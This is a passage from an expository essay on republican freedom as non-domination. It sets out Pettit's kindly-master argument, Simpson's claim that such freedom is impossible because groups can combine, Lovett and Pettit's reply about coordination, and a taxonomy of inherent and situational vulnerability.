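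But *p* could also be low because the gang's leader happens to like the shopkeeper. Her calculation would be the same as if the police protected her, though the philosopher Philip Pettit thinks she would be much less free.

### The kindly master

Pettit defends what he calls a republican view of freedom, after a tradition that runs from the Roman republic to the American and French revolutions. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he explains that on this view a free person is not subject to anyone else's will, even a benevolent one. The opposite is *domination*, which means being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

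The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never punishes him, but the slave can do as he likes only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind tomorrow. Berlin compared freedom to having many open doors. Pettit adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them when he chooses.

The kindly master doesn't control the slave by threats, but he may still affect what the slave does. A slave who knows how much depends on his master's mood has good reason to flatter him and to avoid asking for much.

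An unused power can affect the life of the person under it even when she isn't worried about it. Ingham and Lovett describe a wife whose husband has a legal right to stop her from taking a job. She is sure he would never use it. Employers don't know this, so they don't try to recruit her. She expects this, so she doesn't train for a job. The husband's power has helped keep her at home, although he never wanted that and may not have noticed.

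Domination also doesn't depend on what the person under it wants. Pettit counts the power to block any of her options, even those she would never choose. A slave who followed Epictetus and wanted nothing that his master could withhold would be very hard to threaten, but his master would still dominate him until someone limited the master's power.

Other philosophers doubt that an unused power takes away anyone's freedom. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, mentions Matthew Kramer's example of a giant who could overpower everyone but lives alone. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. Simpson observes that people's reactions depend on the wording, since "She will not interfere, but she could" sounds worse than "She could interfere, but she will not".

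The compliance condition partly supports each side. It uses the victim's present estimate of *p*, so if the giant really is harmless, nobody has to obey him. But if that estimate depends on the giant's good mood, it can rise suddenly, and then the victim has to take into account whatever power the giant had all along.

Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye with no reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. He calls this the *eyeball test*. He doesn't require protection from every possible harm, so people can be victims of crime and still be free, as long as they benefit equally from the system that protects them.

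### Who guards the guards

A state strong enough to protect the shop from the gang is also strong enough to burn it down. The apple owner who hired a strong neighbour faced the same danger from the neighbour. Kant's answer was a public authority under laws that bind everyone equally. Pettit asks what would make such an authority obey its laws.

Pettit's answer depends on a distinction between interference and domination. In an example Simpson reports, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks her to return it only with a day's notice. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him on his own terms, so she doesn't dominate him. If she kept the key because he had annoyed her, or because she had decided drink was bad for him, she would dominate him. Pettit thinks a state can tax and police its citizens without dominating them if they share equally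 in controlling what it does.

Elections give citizens some control, but a government that held elections only as long as it wanted to would still be a kindly master. Somebody has to be able to make it keep holding them. If that is a court with its own soldiers, somebody has to be able to restrain the court, and so on. Each guardian seems to need another, as in the regress in Achilles' notebook.

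One way to stop it is to have the guardians watch each other. Republicans have traditionally favoured a *mixed constitution*, in which no single person or body rules. Polybius and Cicero found one in Rome. Under such a constitution, there is no last guardian who needs guarding. But the guardians might agree to stop checking one another and share what they can take from everyone else.

Pettit therefore ultimately relies on the people. On Simpson's reading, citizens keep the government in check because they are disposed to resist it by voting, protesting, disobeying and, in the extreme case, revolting. A people that can overthrow a government must be very powerful, and Simpson's objection concerns that power.

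### Six against four

Suppose ten equally strong people live on an island, and any six of them can overpower the other four. One of the ten, Ann, has an orchard. The other nine could form 84 different groups of six, any of which could take the orchard from her.

Ann might persuade four friends to stand by her, which would leave only five possible attackers. But if those five want the orchard and one of her friends joins them, she loses it, so she depends on the goodwill of each friend. The islanders might instead appoint six of their number to keep the peace, but those six could rob the other four, who would be too weak to stop them.

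Simpson argues that everyone in every society is in Ann's position. He imagines a slave with three masters, who can interfere with him only if at least two of them act together. In one version, one master wants to attack him and the other two are kind and refuse to help. Each of the kind masters plainly dominates the slave, since he is safe only until one of them changes her mind. In another version, all three are kind, so two would have to change their minds before the slave was in danger. Simpson thinks the slave still lives by their permission and would still be wise to please them.

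Simpson gives a more realistic case from rural India. A Dalit, whom the higher castes treat as untouchable, is taking water from a well that they also use. He is strong, carries a knife and could fight off any one attacker, but an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him. Simpson then supposes that the villagers all come to reject caste and nothing else about them changes, so that the man draws his water without a thought. Pettit holds that a master's good intentions don't make his slave free, so he can't say that the villagers' good intentions make the Dalit free.

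Simpson thinks Pettit also can't reply that people lack the power of a group until they combine, because the people who are supposed to restrain the government haven't combined yet. He compares them to holidaymakers on a beach who can save a swimmer in trouble by forming a human chain, although no chain exists yet and none of them could save him alone.

If people's ability to combine counts as power, any large enough group dominates each person, including the group that protects her from the state. If it doesn't count, the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible, even for kings and generals. It would be impossible among saints too, since only their own goodness would stop them from interfering with each other. A hermit might be free of domination, but Pettit doesn't recommend isolation.

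Simpson also asks whether something other than people's choices could protect a person. People disapprove of those who attack their neighbours, and may do so automatically. But disapproval deters only some thieves and fewer murderers, so someone still has to decide to punish the rest. He allows that machines may one day protect people unintentionally, although Ann would then have to worry about who could switch them off.

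In a related dispute, Christian List and Laura Valentini defend the view that the mere possibility of a constraint makes a person unfree. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) object in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* that on this view people are unfree everywhere.

### Strangers near a park

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, agree that if every group that people might form had the power to interfere, nobody could escape domination, even if those groups restrained themselves. But they deny that every such group has that power.

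They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people who live nearby could attack her together, but none of them could do it alone. Suppose two of them each want to. They still can't do it unless each knows that the other wants to, and both know of some plan, such as a place and time to meet. Neither can easily find out what the other wants, because in a healthy society a person who suggests attacking a jogger is likely to be isolated. So these two have no power over her yet. If they find each other and make a plan, they become a gang, and she needs the law to protect her from it.

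Lovett and Pettit think a group can dominate someone without plotting against him. They imagine a Black customer entering a café in a southern American state in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will help throw him out. They dominate him even if nobody says a word, because they could act together as soon as they wanted to.

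In a healthy democracy, they argue, the people can act together in this way against the government but not against a random individual. Citizens know that others will support them if they protest against abuses of power, and civic groups are ready to organise resistance. Anyone who tried to turn the same people against Ann would be condemned.

This is plausible when the target is random. It is less reassuring for someone most of her neighbours already dislike, since they may know they share this dislike and easily agree on what to do. Lovett and Pettit's own café example shows how well a majority can coordinate against a minority, and they expect government to prevent such situations.

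Ingham and Lovett explain why wanting the same thing isn't enough to make people act together. Suppose two people each gain 10 if they stop a traveller from passing through their town. Each loses 3 by taking part, and they succeed only if both take part. If each expects the other to help, both help, because each gains 7 by helping and nothing by staying at home. If each expects the other to stay at home, neither goes, because each would lose 3 by going out alone. This would be true even if the prize were 1,000. Ingham and Lovett say that the pair can stop the traveller only if they would do so when both cared enough.

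Larger groups have a further difficulty, because each member may hope that others will do the fighting. Ann's orchard attracts nine possible thieves, but only six are needed to rob it.

Ingham and Lovett also don't count every conceivable attacker. A woman's flatmate could conceivably be so determined to keep her indoors that he would go to prison for it. They think his power doesn't make her unfree if nobody would behave differently once everyone knew that he wasn't like that. A low probability of interference isn't enough to pass this test. The husband who would never stop his wife from working fails it, because employers would treat her differently if everyone knew that he never would.

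### Relying on decency

Simpson's *Freedom and Trust* (2019) is a rejoinder to Lovett and Pettit. In his original paper, he had already replied to the suggestion that a group has no power until its members have a joint plan. He argued that a slave with three kind masters has reason to flatter them whether or not they have a joint plan, because they could easily make one. Pettit's theory was supposed to explain what is wrong with having to live like that.

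Lovett and Pettit grant that the slave may have good reason to be afraid, but they say his fear would be of coming under a joint power that the masters don't yet have. This may save their definition of domination, but the slave still has to watch what he says. If the question is whether others can affect his conduct, it matters little that the masters would first have to talk to each other to gain that power.

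It is partly an empirical question how often a single conversation would be enough to bring about an attack. Simpson thinks readers in rich, stable countries underestimate how easily crowds form. He was writing in Ahmedabad, an Indian city where people still remembered anti-Muslim riots from years before. He calls it "a triumph of governance" when such violence is unlikely, and Lovett and Pettit quote the remark with approval.

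Simpson concludes that people can be free only if other people's self-restraint is enough to make them free. Freedom then needs widespread *civic virtue*, which includes not attacking people when one could. Lovett and Pettit put more trust in laws and customs that make it hard for people to band together against anyone. Both views have some merit in the islanders' case. No law could protect Ann if six of her neighbours were determined to ignore it. But they needn't all be virtuous for her to keep her orchard, since some may stay at home only because they expect the others to.

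Even if Simpson is right about domination, it doesn't follow that a crowd can control Ann by threat. A threat can control her only if she knows what the crowd wants and believes it will leave her alone if she complies. The 84 groups that could rob her have made no demands, and nobody can promise anything on their behalf, so they might take her orchard without being able to make her sell it.

Custom can remove this protection. When Indian villages enforced caste, Dalits knew which wells to avoid and what might happen if they didn't, without anyone having to threaten them personally.

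Others draw more radical conclusions about the state. *Domination and Enforcement*, which takes up Simpson's challenge, suggests that a world without a state would be best for individual freedom, if people could get there, but it doesn't recommend abolishing existing states. Elijah (2025), in the Oxford dissertation *Kantian-Republicanism*, starts from the fact that states claim a power ordinary people don't have, to create obligations and enforce them with violence. He argues that if nothing justifies this claim, we should all become anarchists.

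### What institutions can change

People remain exposed even under good laws, for several reasons. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2014), in *Vulnerability*, call this exposure *inherent* when it comes from having a body, depending on others and being attached to them, and *situational* when it comes from circumstances such as poverty or a flood. They call situational vulnerability *pathogenic* when it comes from abuse or injustice, or from attempts to protect people that make things worse.

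They also distinguish being open to a harm from needing help now. Any woman who can bear children could have dangerous complications in childbirth, but a particular pregnant woman's risk depends partly on her health and on whether she can reach a hospital.

The shopkeeper's love for her son and his vulnerability to fire are inherent in this sense, and the law can do little about either. A vaccine, however, may permanently remove a person's vulnerability to a disease. The gang's chance of escaping arrest and her lack of insurance are situational, and institutions can change both. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds point out that a flood may be a temporary setback for a family with insurance and a working government, but can leave a family in a poor country vulnerable for years.

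A master's power over his slave is pathogenic, and the law can do most about it because the law helped to create it. Ingham and Lovett note that a master depends on courts and officials as well as on his foreman. When the courts and officials stop enforcing the master's claim, the slave's body is still as vulnerable to injury and he still cares about the same things, but the master has lost much of what he could use against him.

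Ann is exposed to six of her neighbours because she lives among people as strong as she is, not because of any bad law, so her exposure seems closer to the inherent kind. Institutions can make it harder and riskier for the six to combine against her, but they can't make her as strong as all six together.

Protection can also expose people to new risks. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds give the example of people with cognitive disabilities, who need carers and are therefore at risk of sexual abuse by them. They also cite the sociologist Bryan Turner, who argues that human rights need a strong state to protect them, although states often violate them. An inspector who visits a care home without warning makes abuse harder, as long as the carers can't bribe him.
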